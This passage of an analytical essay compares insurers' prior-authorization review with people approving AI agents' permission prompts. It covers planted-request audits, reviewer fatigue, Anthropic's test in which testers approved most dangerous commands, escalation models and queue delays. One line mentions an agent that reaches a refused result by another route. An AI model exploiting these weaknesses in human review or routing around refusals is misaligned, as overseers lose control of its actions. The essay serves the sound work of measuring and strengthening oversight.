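Most of these problems come from what the rules let insurers leave out. Insurers have to publish percentages but not counts, so one that reports overturning 0% of denials on appeal may have rejected every appeal or received none. They also don't have to break the figures down by type of care. CMS has proposed a rule that would require counts and specify how to calculate each percentage, but still not require a breakdown by type of care.

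More detailed figures can help regulators decide which services need review. Massachusetts required insurers in its private market to submit counts by type of service in 2025. It then barred prior authorization for a wide range of in-network services, including some for which insurers had received many requests and approved nearly all of them. In Medicare Advantage, CMS is running a voluntary pilot to collect data by type of care and expects to require it from 2027. The inspector general wants CMS to collect a record of each request, including which contractor handled it, but CMS has not yet done so. Two House committees approved a bill in July 2026 to monitor prior authorization in Medicare Advantage more closely, according to the AMA.

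All of this would make it easier to see where insurers refuse care. But someone would still have to review individual decisions again to learn whether the care insurers approve was necessary, or whether an uncontested denial was right.

### Having experts decide again

A more direct way to check whether a reviewer decides well is to have experts with enough time re-examine a random sample of the decisions. The inspector general's 2022 study did this for denials, and it is probably the best available evidence on how often Medicare Advantage plans refuse care they should cover.

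HHS OIG selected 250 prior authorization denials that 15 of the largest insurers issued in the first week of June 2019, and 247 were suitable for review. Specialists in Medicare's coverage rules checked each file. If the decision depended on medical need, a physician read the records. If that physician thought the care was necessary, a panel of three physicians discussed the case and had to agree. A coverage specialist then checked that the request met the other rules.

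They concluded that 13.3% of denials were for requests that met Medicare's rules (95% confidence interval 8.9% to 19.3%). Plans reversed every wrong denial in the sample that someone appealed, but they had reversed only about a fifth of all the wrong denials within three months.

Overturn rates give a very different picture. According to KFF, plans reversed more than eight in ten appealed denials in 2019, the year the sample came from. Applying that rate to all denials would have overestimated the share of wrong ones about sixfold. Some of the gap probably arises because people appeal their better cases, and some because appeals can succeed on new documents.

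The 13.3% could be somewhat low. If the first physician judged the care unnecessary, the denial normally counted as correct without going to a panel, but a finding that the care was necessary had to be upheld in a discussion between three physicians. The procedure was therefore more likely to correct mistaken findings that care was necessary than mistaken findings that it was unnecessary. The experts also saw only the records that the insurers supplied.

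The result also depends on the standard used. One plan refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare has no such rule, so HHS OIG counted the denial as wrong. But CMS told the office that insurers could add their own criteria as long as these didn't contradict Medicare's, and the office could not determine whether some of the denials were allowed on that basis. A federal rule has since stated more clearly that plans may not be more restrictive than traditional Medicare. A company that re-examines decisions about its agents will also have to choose a standard, because an action can be exactly what the user wanted and still break the company's policy. The experts need to know in advance whether they are checking the action against the user's wishes or the policy.

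The study's biggest limitation for our purposes is that it sampled no approvals. Suppose plans receive 1,000 requests and deny 50 of them, or 5%, the 2018 rate. About 7 of those denials are wrong and 43 are right. The false refusal rate is then probably below 1%, which is rather good. But the catch rate could be almost anything. The plans caught every bad request if all 950 approvals were right, but only 43 of 138, or 31%, if 95 of those approvals were for unnecessary care.

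So a proper test has to sample approvals too, which is difficult when bad requests are rare. The two reviewers each approved 970 of 1,000 requests, so an expert could easily check all 30 refusals from each. But the discerning reviewer's approvals contain only one dangerous action, and a random sample of 250 would have about a one in four chance of including it. A sample of the same size from the random reviewer's approvals would contain two or three on average, but could easily contain just one. An expert who found exactly one would therefore still have little idea which reviewer had approved it.

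### Planting requests with a known answer

If dangerous requests are too rare to study, an organization can insert requests it knows are bad into the ordinary queue, without telling the reviewer which they are, and count how many the reviewer refuses. Anthropic's test with 1,053 paid testers worked roughly this way.

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026) recommends that organizations running AI agents conduct such tests using invented failures, outputs already known to be bad, and replays of past near misses. For an invented case, the designers already know the right answer. For a past case, experts work out the answer with plenty of time, and the organization compares it with what reviewers decide under a normal workload. The differences show which known kinds of failure the reviewers are missing.

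Planted requests can only test for problems that somebody has thought of, so a reviewer who catches every planted database deletion might still approve a new kind of harmful action. The requests also have to look ordinary, or the test will measure how well reviewers spot tests. The system has to block any planted action that a reviewer approves.

A more basic difficulty is deciding how many requests to plant. If a reviewer refuses 8 of 10 planted requests, the 95% confidence interval for their catch rate runs from about 44% to 97%, which is too wide to tell a poor reviewer from an excellent one. If they refuse 80 of 100, it runs from about 71% to 87%, so the organization will want to plant many. But adding 90 to a queue of 1,000 that already contains 10 dangerous requests would raise the share that should be refused from 1% to about 9%. Reviewers may well become more alert as a result, and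 their measured catch rate would then be higher than their usual one.

People tend to miss what they are looking for more often when it is rare, and there is good evidence for this from a different task. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or normal. When only 10% of the images showed cancerous cells, the students missed 51% of those images, even though the experimenters had told them the proportion.

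Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an online platform where people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. The 290 participants did the same task. For everyone, 20% of the images that the platform wanted labelled showed a cancerous cell. The other third of the images, mixed in with these, had known answers, and participants learned after each one whether they had been right. Some participants saw cancerous cells in 20% of these feedback images, and others in 50%. Separately, some answered yes or no, while others estimated the probability that the cell was cancerous.

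When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, participants missed about 35 to 40% of the cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15% of the normal ones. At 50%, misses fell and false alarms rose, making the errors much more evenly balanced. The experimenters had changed only the known cases mixed in with the images that the platform wanted labelled, much as an organization does when it plants requests in a queue.

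It is less clear that participants got better at telling the cells apart. They may only have become more suspicious, in which case the difference between the catch rate and the false refusal rate might hardly change. It's also unclear whether the feedback itself or just the number of cancerous cells mattered. By my calculation, participants with balanced feedback saw cancerous cells in about 30% of all their images, compared with 20% for the others.

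Epping and colleagues recommend keeping two sets of known cases. One is for measurement, and bad cases should be as rare in it as they are in real work. The other is for training, where reviewers get feedback and bad cases can be much more common. I think this is good advice for approval queues, but keeping bad cases rare makes measurement slow. Suppose an operations team handles 200 tickets a week, of which 1% are dangerous. If it plants one dangerous ticket per thousand, the base rate barely changes, but collecting 100 results takes almost ten years. If it plants ten per thousand, collecting 100 results takes about a year, but the base rate roughly doubles to 2%. Most teams would probably have to accept a rate closer to ten per thousand and assume that the measured catch rate is slightly too high.

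Known cases can also help correct the answers. In the field experiment, the researchers averaged nine people's probability estimates for each image, then adjusted the averages using the images with known answers. With 20% feedback, the adjusted averages missed about 9% of cancerous cells and raised false alarms on about 3% of normal ones. When the researchers combined nine yes-or-no answers instead, they missed 28% of cancerous cells. However, adjusting each person's estimates separately raised that person's miss rate to around 60%. Very few approval queues will have nine people to review each action, so this method may be more useful for labelling images than for approving commands.

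The experiment covered only one task, and the participants chose to enter a contest. An engineer who reviews tickets has other work and sees many kinds of requests. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over, but I wouldn't rely on its size.

### What an agent queue has to record

An organization that keeps only the number of approvals and refusals can't run any of these tests. For each request, it would need at least the following:

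- **The exact action, the user's instructions, and what the reviewer saw.** An expert who re-examines the decision needs to know what the user wanted. They also need to know what was on the reviewer's screen, in order to tell a careless decision from a badly informed one.
- **The decision and who made it, for approvals as well as refusals.** This should include actions that a standing rule or an automated reviewer allowed. Otherwise nobody can sample the approvals, which is where the missed requests are.
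- **When the request arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they answered.** Reid and colleagues suggest tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers look at them and how many they approve per hour. A short look doesn't prove that the review was bad, since some requests are easy, but a reviewer who spends two seconds on every long command is worth checking.
- **What happened afterwards.** If someone reverses the decision, the record should give the reason, as Yaver proposes for insurers. If the reviewer refused, it should show what the agent tried next, because an agent that gets the same result by another route has made the refusal pointless.
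- **The type of action, the agent and the reviewer.** The inspector general could identify naviHealth's high denial rate only because the data showed which contractor had handled each request.
- **Whether the request was planted, and the right answer.** The reviewer must not be able to see this. Analysts should also leave planted requests out of the ordinary approval rate.

An operations team with a shared queue could realistically keep these records. The records are much less useful to a single user at a terminal, who will rarely see enough dangerous prompts to estimate their own catch rate. The company that makes the agent could combine results from many users, but it would have to collect their instructions and commands, and many organizations would not want those to leave their systems.

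## Rubber-stamping as requests accumulate

A reviewer may stop examining requests for at least three reasons. They may have seen so many similar prompts that they no longer take in the words, which psychologists call habituation. They may see bad requests so rarely that they stop expecting one. Or the prompts may be so obscure that reading them doesn't help.

Suppose an agent runs a project's tests after every change and asks for permission each time. After the user has approved forty of these prompts, the agent asks to run a command that runs the tests and also deletes a folder of data. The user might approve it because it looks like the other forty, because none of those did any harm, or because the deletion is inside a script with a harmless name. These mistakes look the same but need different remedies. Fewer prompts would help a user who approves out of habit, but if the user can't see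 the deletion, only a clearer prompt would help.

Each cause should show up differently in a reviewer's record. Habituation builds up, so the catch rate should fall as the reviewer sees more prompts. The effect of rarity depends on the mix of requests, so even a fresh reviewer should miss more bad ones when they expect few, as the students who looked for cancerous blood cells did. An obscure prompt is as hard to judge at the start of the day as at the end, so rest won't make it clearer.

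Many software practitioners admit that they don't read every permission request carefully. Of the 107 who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions about this, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (some gave more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. The true share is probably higher, since the figure relies on people reporting their own carelessness.

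They relax less on some requests than on others, though. In the same survey, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. This is a sensible way to use limited attention, but it depends on the prompt showing what kind of request it is, so the deletion inside the test script would not trigger the extra care.

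Reviewers may also become less able to judge requests over time. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people who rely on automation for long periods gradually lose the skills they need to oversee it. A developer who has stopped writing shell commands, for example, may eventually find it hard to judge prompts that contain them. Their position paper draws mostly on research into other kinds of automation and doesn't measure this effect in agent approvals.

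### One dangerous command per session

The most direct evidence on how people answer agent prompts over a long session comes from a test that Anthropic published in August 2026. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and answered Claude Code's permission prompts. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured.

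Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one prompt to show a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated reviewer.

The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed only 6 that testers refused. The other two numbers in this table follow by subtraction.

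| | Program blocked the command | Program allowed the command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The program caught nearly everything the testers caught. Testers refused about 5% of the 116 commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. A person who reads prompts the way these testers did would add very little as a second check after the program.

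The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The program's refusal rate stayed flat.

Habituation and the rarity of dangerous prompts could each explain this decline. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts has had 50 repetitions and has also learned that dangerous ones are rare. To separate the two effects, an experiment would have to vary the share of dangerous prompts while keeping the total number the same. The obscurity of the commands can't easily explain the decline unless the later ones were harder to read.

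However, testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, so the later fall to 5% is the smaller part of the problem. They may not have understood the commands, or they may have brought the habit of approving from earlier work with agents. Shorter sessions would do little about either. Even if a break after every 50 prompts restored testers completely, they would still catch only about 17%.

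Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless prompts, so we can't calculate their score (the catch rate minus the false refusal rate). Claude Code's ordinary users refuse about 3% of all prompts. If the testers refused harmless prompts at that rate, they would have scored about 14 out of 100 early in a session and about 2 after 50 prompts, when they would have been refusing harmful prompts only slightly more often than harmless ones.

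These results call for caution because Anthropic published them in the announcement that made its automated reviewer the default, so it was using a test of its own product to justify a product change. The results also depend on which commands were tested. The automated reviewer is designed to block destructive and irreversible actions, so it should do well on clearly dangerous commands, but it might do much worse on ambiguous ones, like deleting remote branches after a vague instruction. Clearly dangerous commands should be easier for people too, so this is more of a problem for the automated reviewer's 89% than for the testers' 13.6%.

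The testers also would have lost nothing if a command had wiped the project, and some may have assumed, correctly, that the study wouldn't let them do real damage. Developers working on their own projects would probably catch more.

Other features of the test could have made the testers more careful than ordinary users. They knew someone was evaluating them. The dangerous command also replaced an ordinary one, so it may have looked out of place, whereas real overreach often looks like a plausible next step. The net effect is unclear. The people who answered every prompt in Yan's study refused about 60% of the overreach, though under easier conditions. The 13.6% figure is therefore not a good estimate of how well people review agent actions in general.

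The testers' lack of a stake is less likely to explain the decline, because testers who saw the dangerous command early had no stake either. But Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the command's position. If it didn't, testers who clicked through prompts quickly might have been more likely to get through 50 of them before seeing the command. Anthropic also doesn't say how many testers were in the late group. If there were 100, a catch rate of 5% would have a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 11%, which is still below 17%.

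The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to click "OK" every few steps won't behave safely, and thinks the automated reviewer is better. But he points out that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's claims about resisting hostile instructions.

### Why users reject so many plans

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and 3% of individual permission requests. Anthropic takes this gap as evidence that users scrutinize plans more. They may well, but there could be a large gap even if users paid equal attention to both.

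A plan has many steps, and one bad step is enough for a user to reject it. Suppose users object to 3% of steps, and each objection is independent of the others. They will object to at least one step in 39% of 16-step plans, since 1 − 0.97¹⁶ is about 0.39. The exact match is a coincidence, since real plans vary in length and a user who dislikes one step will often dislike the next. Still, users could reject plans thirteen times as often as individual steps even if they reviewed both equally carefully.

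Rejecting a plan also means something different from refusing a command. A user who rejects a plan may want a better one, perhaps with fewer files changed, and rejecting it wastes little work because the agent hasn't started the task. Refusing a command interrupts a task already under way, and the command often follows from something the user has accepted. Users who ask for a plan also usually intend to review it, probably because the task is large or difficult. They can read a plan in ordinary language, while a prompt may show them a command they don't understand.

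So we can't infer from the 39% how many dangerous plans users would catch. Many rejections are probably about taste or scope, and a user who cares about which software library the agent uses may still overlook a deletion in step 12. A company could test this by planting the same dangerous action in a plan for some users and in a permission prompt for others.

Reviewing a plan carefully can also make people less careful afterwards. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. Such developers may study the plan closely and then approve every command that seems to be part of it.

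### A rubber stamp that says no

Users of AI agents mostly approve requests, but reviewers can rubber-stamp denials too. In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that doctors at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, were signing denials in bulk through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna uses PxDx to decide whether to pay for tests and treatments that patients have already had, so it isn't prior authorization. But as in prior authorization, the decision depends on whether the care was medically necessary, and a doctor employed by the insurer signs the denial.

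Cigna's system lists the diagnoses that the company accepts as reasons for each test or procedure, and software compares the codes on a claim with that list. If they match, Cigna can pay automatically; otherwise, the claim goes to one of the company's medical directors for denial. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," said one, who estimated that 50 denials took ten seconds.

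According to internal documents that ProPublica reviewed, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work in total. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in those two months. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard that showed how quickly they had cleared these cases.

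Cost helps explain why an insurer would want such a system. Former executives said denying a claim through the normal review by a nurse and a medical director can cost a few hundred dollars. Cigna therefore found it cheaper to pay many small bills without question.

In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list. It had been paying every claim for this test without review. It added the test after estimating that it would deny more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. Cigna would have lost money if each denial had cost a few hundred dollars to process, so the denials made financial sense only if doctors spent very little time on each one.

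ProPublica also describes a patient, himself a physician, who had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna denied the claim as medically unnecessary. He appealed, and a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, which would leave about 285,000 of 300,000 denials uncontested. In 2023, the chair of a House committee requesting documents from Cigna noted that members of the company's Medicare Advantage plans appealed about one in five prior authorization denials and that about 80% of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. The PxDx denials were for much cheaper care, so patients had less reason to appeal.

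A denial that nobody examined can still be correct. Alan Muney, the former pediatrician who developed the system, said its purpose was to stop payment for care that was unneeded or even harmful. Whether it did so depends mainly on the quality of the list. But a doctor who signs every denial the software proposes doesn't make the decisions more accurate, because they sign the wrong denials along with the right ones.

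If the former employees' account is accurate, Cigna's doctors, like Anthropic's testers, habitually accepted what a computer proposed. This habit let the agent's actions through in the testers' case, but it blocked payment at Cigna because the software there proposed denials. An operations team's habitual answer could likewise depend on whether its software marks tickets as "approve" or "refuse" before anyone opens them.

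The causes were probably different, though. Two former Cigna doctors complained that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient, so obscurity may have played a part. But a doctor who signs 50 denials in ten seconds can't examine them, however alert they are. The former employees describe a process that Cigna designed to need almost no examination, which would explain the quick denials without habituation.

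Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say Cigna's doctors rejected claims without examining them. In a later statement, Cigna (2023) describes PxDx as simple code-matching software that speeds up payments to physicians. It also says that patients are not denied care because the review happens after treatment.

The company defended itself more fully in a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025). It says medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information, and approved a denial only if they agreed with it. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't offer another. It also argues that patients who used doctors in Cigna's network generally shouldn't have received a bill for the denied amount.

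If a doctor only has to check whether two codes match, the review may take very little time, but it is then hard to see why a doctor is needed. The lawsuits are about a similar problem. Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023, alleging that their plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary.

In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge at the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also found that three of the six patients had not gone through PxDx. But he allowed the others to argue that Cigna had breached its legal duty to plan members. In his view, the plans' wording did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as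 a medical director pushes the button".

This doesn't establish that Cigna's doctors worked that way, because the judge had to assume the patients' account was true when deciding whether they had a valid legal claim. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) admits using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary, but denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

The case was still at an early stage in August 2026, three years after it began. Only two of the original patients remained after both sides agreed to dismiss a third, according to the *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the patients to ask the court to let them represent everyone in the same position, with written arguments on that request continuing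 until March 2027. The court had scheduled a trial for November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut. Neither the former employees' account nor Cigna's has yet been through a trial.

### When more review lets more danger through

An organization that runs agents can decide how many of their actions to send to a person for review. *Oversight Has a Capacity* models this choice for a reviewer who gets tired. In the model, a program scores each action's risk from 0 to 100, allows actions that score below a threshold, and sends the rest to the reviewer. The escalation rate is the share of actions sent to the reviewer.

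The reviewer's reliability is the chance that they catch a dangerous action when they see it. It depends on ℓ, the number of actions they have reviewed so far, and on their capacity, C. Reliability is 100% until ℓ reaches C. After that it is:

1 − 0.02 × (ℓ − C), but never less than 0.2

A reviewer with a capacity of 25 reviews therefore catches every dangerous action among the first 25. Their chance of catching one falls to 80% at the 35th review and to 20% from the 65th onwards.

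The paper applies this to 125 agent actions that its author labelled by hand. Sending too few of them to the reviewer lets dangerous actions through, and sending too many tires the reviewer, so the best escalation rate is somewhere in between.

| Reviewer's capacity (C) | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through if the reviewer sees everything |
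| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If a reviewer with a capacity of 25 is sent all 125 actions, they do about the last 60 reviews at the lowest level of reliability. Sending only 80 actions (64%) cuts that number to about 15. The program now wrongly allows some dangerous actions, but the reviewer catches enough of the others to more than make up for it.

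This is a simulation, and the author assumed its fatigue curve rather than fitting it to the behaviour of real reviewers. The paper acknowledges that the result follows directly from this assumption. If reviewers didn't tire, sending them more actions would never let more danger through.

Anthropic's experiment is a rough check on the assumption. The testers' catch rate fell as prompts accumulated, so the curve seems to slope in the right direction. But the model's reviewer starts by catching everything, whereas the testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, slightly worse than the model's reviewer does when exhausted. When reviewers start that low, fatigue can't reduce their catch rate by much, so cutting the number of requests would probably prevent fewer mistakes than the model predicts. Making each request easier to judge might help more.

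The mix of actions is also unusual, because about two thirds of them (83 of 125) count as dangerous in the paper, while the share in an ordinary queue is probably tiny. Reviewers in an ordinary queue would spend nearly all their attention on harmless requests, so the case for sending them fewer could be even stronger, provided the program can identify which ones to leave out. Which actions count as dangerous also isn't always clear. When the author had a language model label the same actions while playing three different reviewers, the cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe.

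The model also leaves out some things that affect real reviewers. They can recover after lunch or a night's sleep, and they may deliberately hurry when a backlog builds up, even if they aren't tired.

An organization could plant dangerous requests at random points in its reviewers' sessions and measure how the catch rate changes with the number of requests already reviewed. The catch rate at the start of a session is especially important. If reviewers miss most dangerous requests even then, sending them fewer requests won't be enough to make the review effective.

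## What waiting costs

Even an alert reviewer delays good requests along with bad ones. The patient with the broken hip stays in a hospital bed, without the therapy her physician ordered, while the hospital prepares the request, the request sits unopened at the insurer, and a nurse reads it.

Getting approval takes the requester's staff time, plus time in the queue and under review, and harm may occur in the meantime. These problems have different remedies. For example, hiring more nurses to review requests would shorten an insurer's queue, but it wouldn't help the hospital find a missing record.

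Agents write requests almost instantly, so nearly all the human time goes to reviewing them. Answering the 720 prompts in OpenAI's illustration would take 96 minutes at roughly eight seconds per prompt, as in Yan's study. But if the user took an average of two minutes to notice each prompt, the agent would be idle for 24 hours.

### How long patients wait

The best measurements come from clinics' own records. *Integrating Prior Authorization Into Clinical Workflows for Care Access and Practitioner Experience* (Chen, Carpenter and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,551 radiotherapy cases at seven sites of a New York health system. Under the old process, the median time from the physician's prescription to the insurer's approval was 4.2 business days. KFF's median of about one day is much shorter, partly because it leaves out preparation time, though the two figures are also for different services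 and years.

Three of the sites then adopted software that detects a new prescription, collects the records the insurer wants, compares the case with the insurer's criteria and flags anything missing. The median fell to 2.8 business days, and the share of cases with a denial fell from 7.6% to 2.6%. Fewer denials can't explain much of the shorter median, since the change affected only about one case in twenty. More likely, insurers received complete requests sooner. Physicians also prescribed much the same treatments as before, so they don't seem to have gotten faster approvals by switching to treatments insurers prefer.

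Other changes over those years could account for part of the improvement, because the comparison was mostly with earlier cases and the software was not randomly assigned to sites. At least one author works for the software's maker. Even with the software, the slowest tenth of cases took about 12 business days or more.

Waits vary a lot between specialties. Chen and colleagues cite research that found delays of 7 days for certain inflammatory bowel disease drugs, or 29 if someone had to appeal. For knee replacements, the mean delay was 26 days with a standard deviation of 35, so a minority of patients must have waited far longer than a month.

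Patients' own accounts are weaker evidence. In *The Patient Experience of Prior Authorization for Cancer Care*, Chino, Baez and colleagues (2023) surveyed 178 cancer patients who had been through prior authorization. Of these, 69% reported a delay, and 73% of those (about half of all respondents) said it lasted two weeks or more.

However, the researchers recruited respondents through social media and the email lists of cancer advocacy groups, which probably attracted people with bad experiences. Most respondents were women, and 92% were under 65. The researchers also asked anyone who had needed several authorizations to describe the most memorable one, and people are more likely to remember a month's delay than a quick approval. The survey shows that long waits happen in cancer care, but it doesn't establish that half of cancer patients wait two weeks.

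### Staff time and harm

In December 2025, the AMA surveyed 1,000 practising physicians about prior authorization, 600 of them specialists and 400 primary care doctors (West, *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge*). They reported an average of 40 requests per physician per week, which took 13 hours of physician and staff time, or about 20 minutes per request. Two in five employed staff who worked only on prior authorization. The telephone is still the most common way to request approval for medical services (Henry, 2026, *Only 1 in 3 doctors trusts insurers’ prior authorization promises*), which may help explain the time spent.

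Nobody timed this work; physicians gave their "best estimate" of the requests and hours in the previous week, including their staff's work, according to the AMA's question list (2026). Physicians may not know exactly how long their staff spend on the phone, and the AMA campaigns against prior authorization. The estimates probably show that the burden is large, but I wouldn't rely on the difference between 13 hours and, say, 10.

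Chino and colleagues cite an estimate that prior authorization costs academic radiotherapy centres at least $40 million in clinician time, although insurers eventually approved 85% of the services. Chen and colleagues cite research in which the cost per patient ranges from $27 to $100, depending on whether the case needs a peer-to-peer call. This money isn't necessarily wasted, because the 15% that insurers didn't approve may include expensive treatments that patients didn't need.

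The 20 minutes may also discourage physicians from requesting care they have doubts about. An agent lacks this reason to hold back because making a request takes it almost no time. Unless the organization limits the number of requests, the reviewer's time is the only limit.

Evidence about harm is harder to interpret. In the AMA survey, 95% of physicians said prior authorization delays necessary care, and 26% said it had led to a serious adverse event, such as a hospitalization, a permanent impairment or a death. But the question was whether this had ever happened to a patient in their care. A physician who makes 40 requests a week makes roughly 19,000 in ten years, and would answer yes whether they had seen one such event in that time or one every month. So we can learn little from the 26% figure about how often a delayed request injures someone.

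Chino and colleagues found in their survey that 13 of 178 patients received a different treatment because the delay had forced a new plan, even though the insurer eventually approved the original one. The survey didn't measure whether these patients did worse. In the research on inflammatory bowel disease, longer delays were associated with poorer outcomes, but complicated cases may both take longer to approve and turn out worse anyway. The evidence that prior authorization delays care is therefore much better than the evidence on how much harm the delays do.

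### The federal deadlines

Since January 2026, the limits of seven calendar days for standard requests and 72 hours for urgent ones have applied to Medicaid and the Children's Health Insurance Program as well as Medicare Advantage. The rule from CMS (2024) exempts Affordable Care Act marketplace plans from the time limits and doesn't cover employer plans at all.

The rule also excludes drugs. In April 2026, CMS (2026) proposed limits of 24 hours for urgent drug requests and 72 hours for standard ones. For other care, an insurer can sometimes extend the seven-day limit to 14 days, according to Manatt's *CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization, Create New APIs*.

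Since the median standard decision takes about a day, the seven-day limit mostly affects the slow cases. Some are slow because the insurer is waiting for a record. An insurer running out of time can refuse such a request for lack of evidence, which meets the deadline but leaves the patient waiting for an appeal. A deadline also doesn't reduce the days a clinic spends preparing the request.

### Why queues lengthen suddenly

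A queue that has worked well for months can become very slow after a small increase in requests. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to people who check AI output:

mean wait = [u / (1 − u)] × [(1 + v) / 2] × mean review time

Here u is the share of the reviewer's time spent reviewing, and v measures how uneven the review times are (their variance divided by the square of their mean). If every review takes equally long, v is 0. The wait doesn't include the review itself.

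Suppose one engineer reviews agents' requests and takes two minutes on each, on average, so she can handle at most 30 an hour. The table shows the mean wait in minutes. In the last column, the average review still takes two minutes, but nine requests in ten take one minute and the tenth takes eleven.

| Requests per hour | u | Wait if all reviews take 2 minutes (v = 0) | Wait if v = 1 | Wait if one in ten takes 11 minutes (v = 2.25) |
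| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 24 | 0.8 | 4 | 8 | 13 |
| 27 | 0.9 | 9 | 18 | 29 |
| 28.5 | 0.95 | 19 | 38 | 62 |

Increasing the load from 27 requests an hour to 28.5 adds less than 6%, but it more than doubles the wait because the engineer has less spare time to recover from a burst of requests. Ten extra requests add 20 minutes of work. She clears that backlog in about 40 minutes if new requests take up half her time, but needs nearly seven hours if they take up 95% of it, and another burst will probably arrive before then. At 30 requests an hour or more, the backlog never stabilizes.

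Long reviews also have a disproportionate effect on waiting, since everyone behind an eleven-minute review has to wait for it. A change that reduces the average review time can even lengthen the queue if it makes review times more uneven. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but some mistakes get past the reviewer and take a long time to repair later. If a task arrives every two hours on average, the formula gives a mean wait of 33 minutes without the AI and 42 with it. An approval queue could have the same problem if the people who approve requests also have to clean up after bad ones.

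The formula assumes one reviewer and requests that arrive independently at random. Sharing a queue between reviewers shortens waits considerably. With v = 1, if two engineers shared twice the requests and were each busy 90% of the time, the wait would be about 9 minutes instead of 18. Bursts of requests lengthen waits, and agents may well produce them, for example if a company starts many similar jobs at once.

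When each agent stops until it gets an answer, the queue also can't be longer than the number of agents. At 28.5 requests an hour and v = 1, the formula implies that about 18 requests are waiting on average, which is impossible for a company with ten such agents. The formula would overstate that company's queue, but many of its agents would still be idle.

### Short queues can hide lost scrutiny

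Tired reviewers may miss more, but a fresh reviewer can also have a good reason to check less when the queue is long. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, the reviewer glances at each AI draft, estimates the chance that it contains an error and decides how long to check it. Checking reduces the risk of a costly mistake but makes everyone else in the queue wait longer. The best policy is to check only the drafts whose chance of error is above a threshold:

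threshold = θ / (κ × K)

θ is the cost of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other work. κ is how quickly checking removes the remaining risk, and K is the loss if an error gets through. As the queue becomes more congested, θ rises and so does the threshold. The reviewer lets more drafts through unchecked and spends less time on the rest.

In the paper's example, scrutiny falls as risky drafts become more common while the total number of drafts stays the same. The threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 40% chance of error gets about 40 minutes of checking before the change and only 6 minutes after it.

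This model uses invented numbers, so it doesn't establish how real reviewers behave, but some evidence from patent offices points the same way. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites a study of patent examiners whose promotions left them less time per application. After being promoted, they searched less for earlier inventions and granted more patents, and the patents they granted were less likely to be valid.

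The engineer with 28.5 requests an hour and v = 1 has a strong incentive to rush. If she cuts her average review from two minutes to one, the mean wait falls from 38 minutes to less than one. A manager who tracks only waiting times would consider this a success, even if the engineer now misses most of the dangerous requests. Waiting times are therefore useful only alongside review times and some measure of the catch rate, such as a test with planted requests.

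A company could hire more reviewers instead, but this may not help for long. Naito points out that the number of requests multiplied by the time each one needs can't exceed the time reviewers have. If the workload grows by 30% a year, it doubles in about 2.6 years, so doubling the reviewers' capacity would be enough for about that long. If a company's use of agents doubles every six months, the added capacity would last only six months.

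### When nobody answers in time

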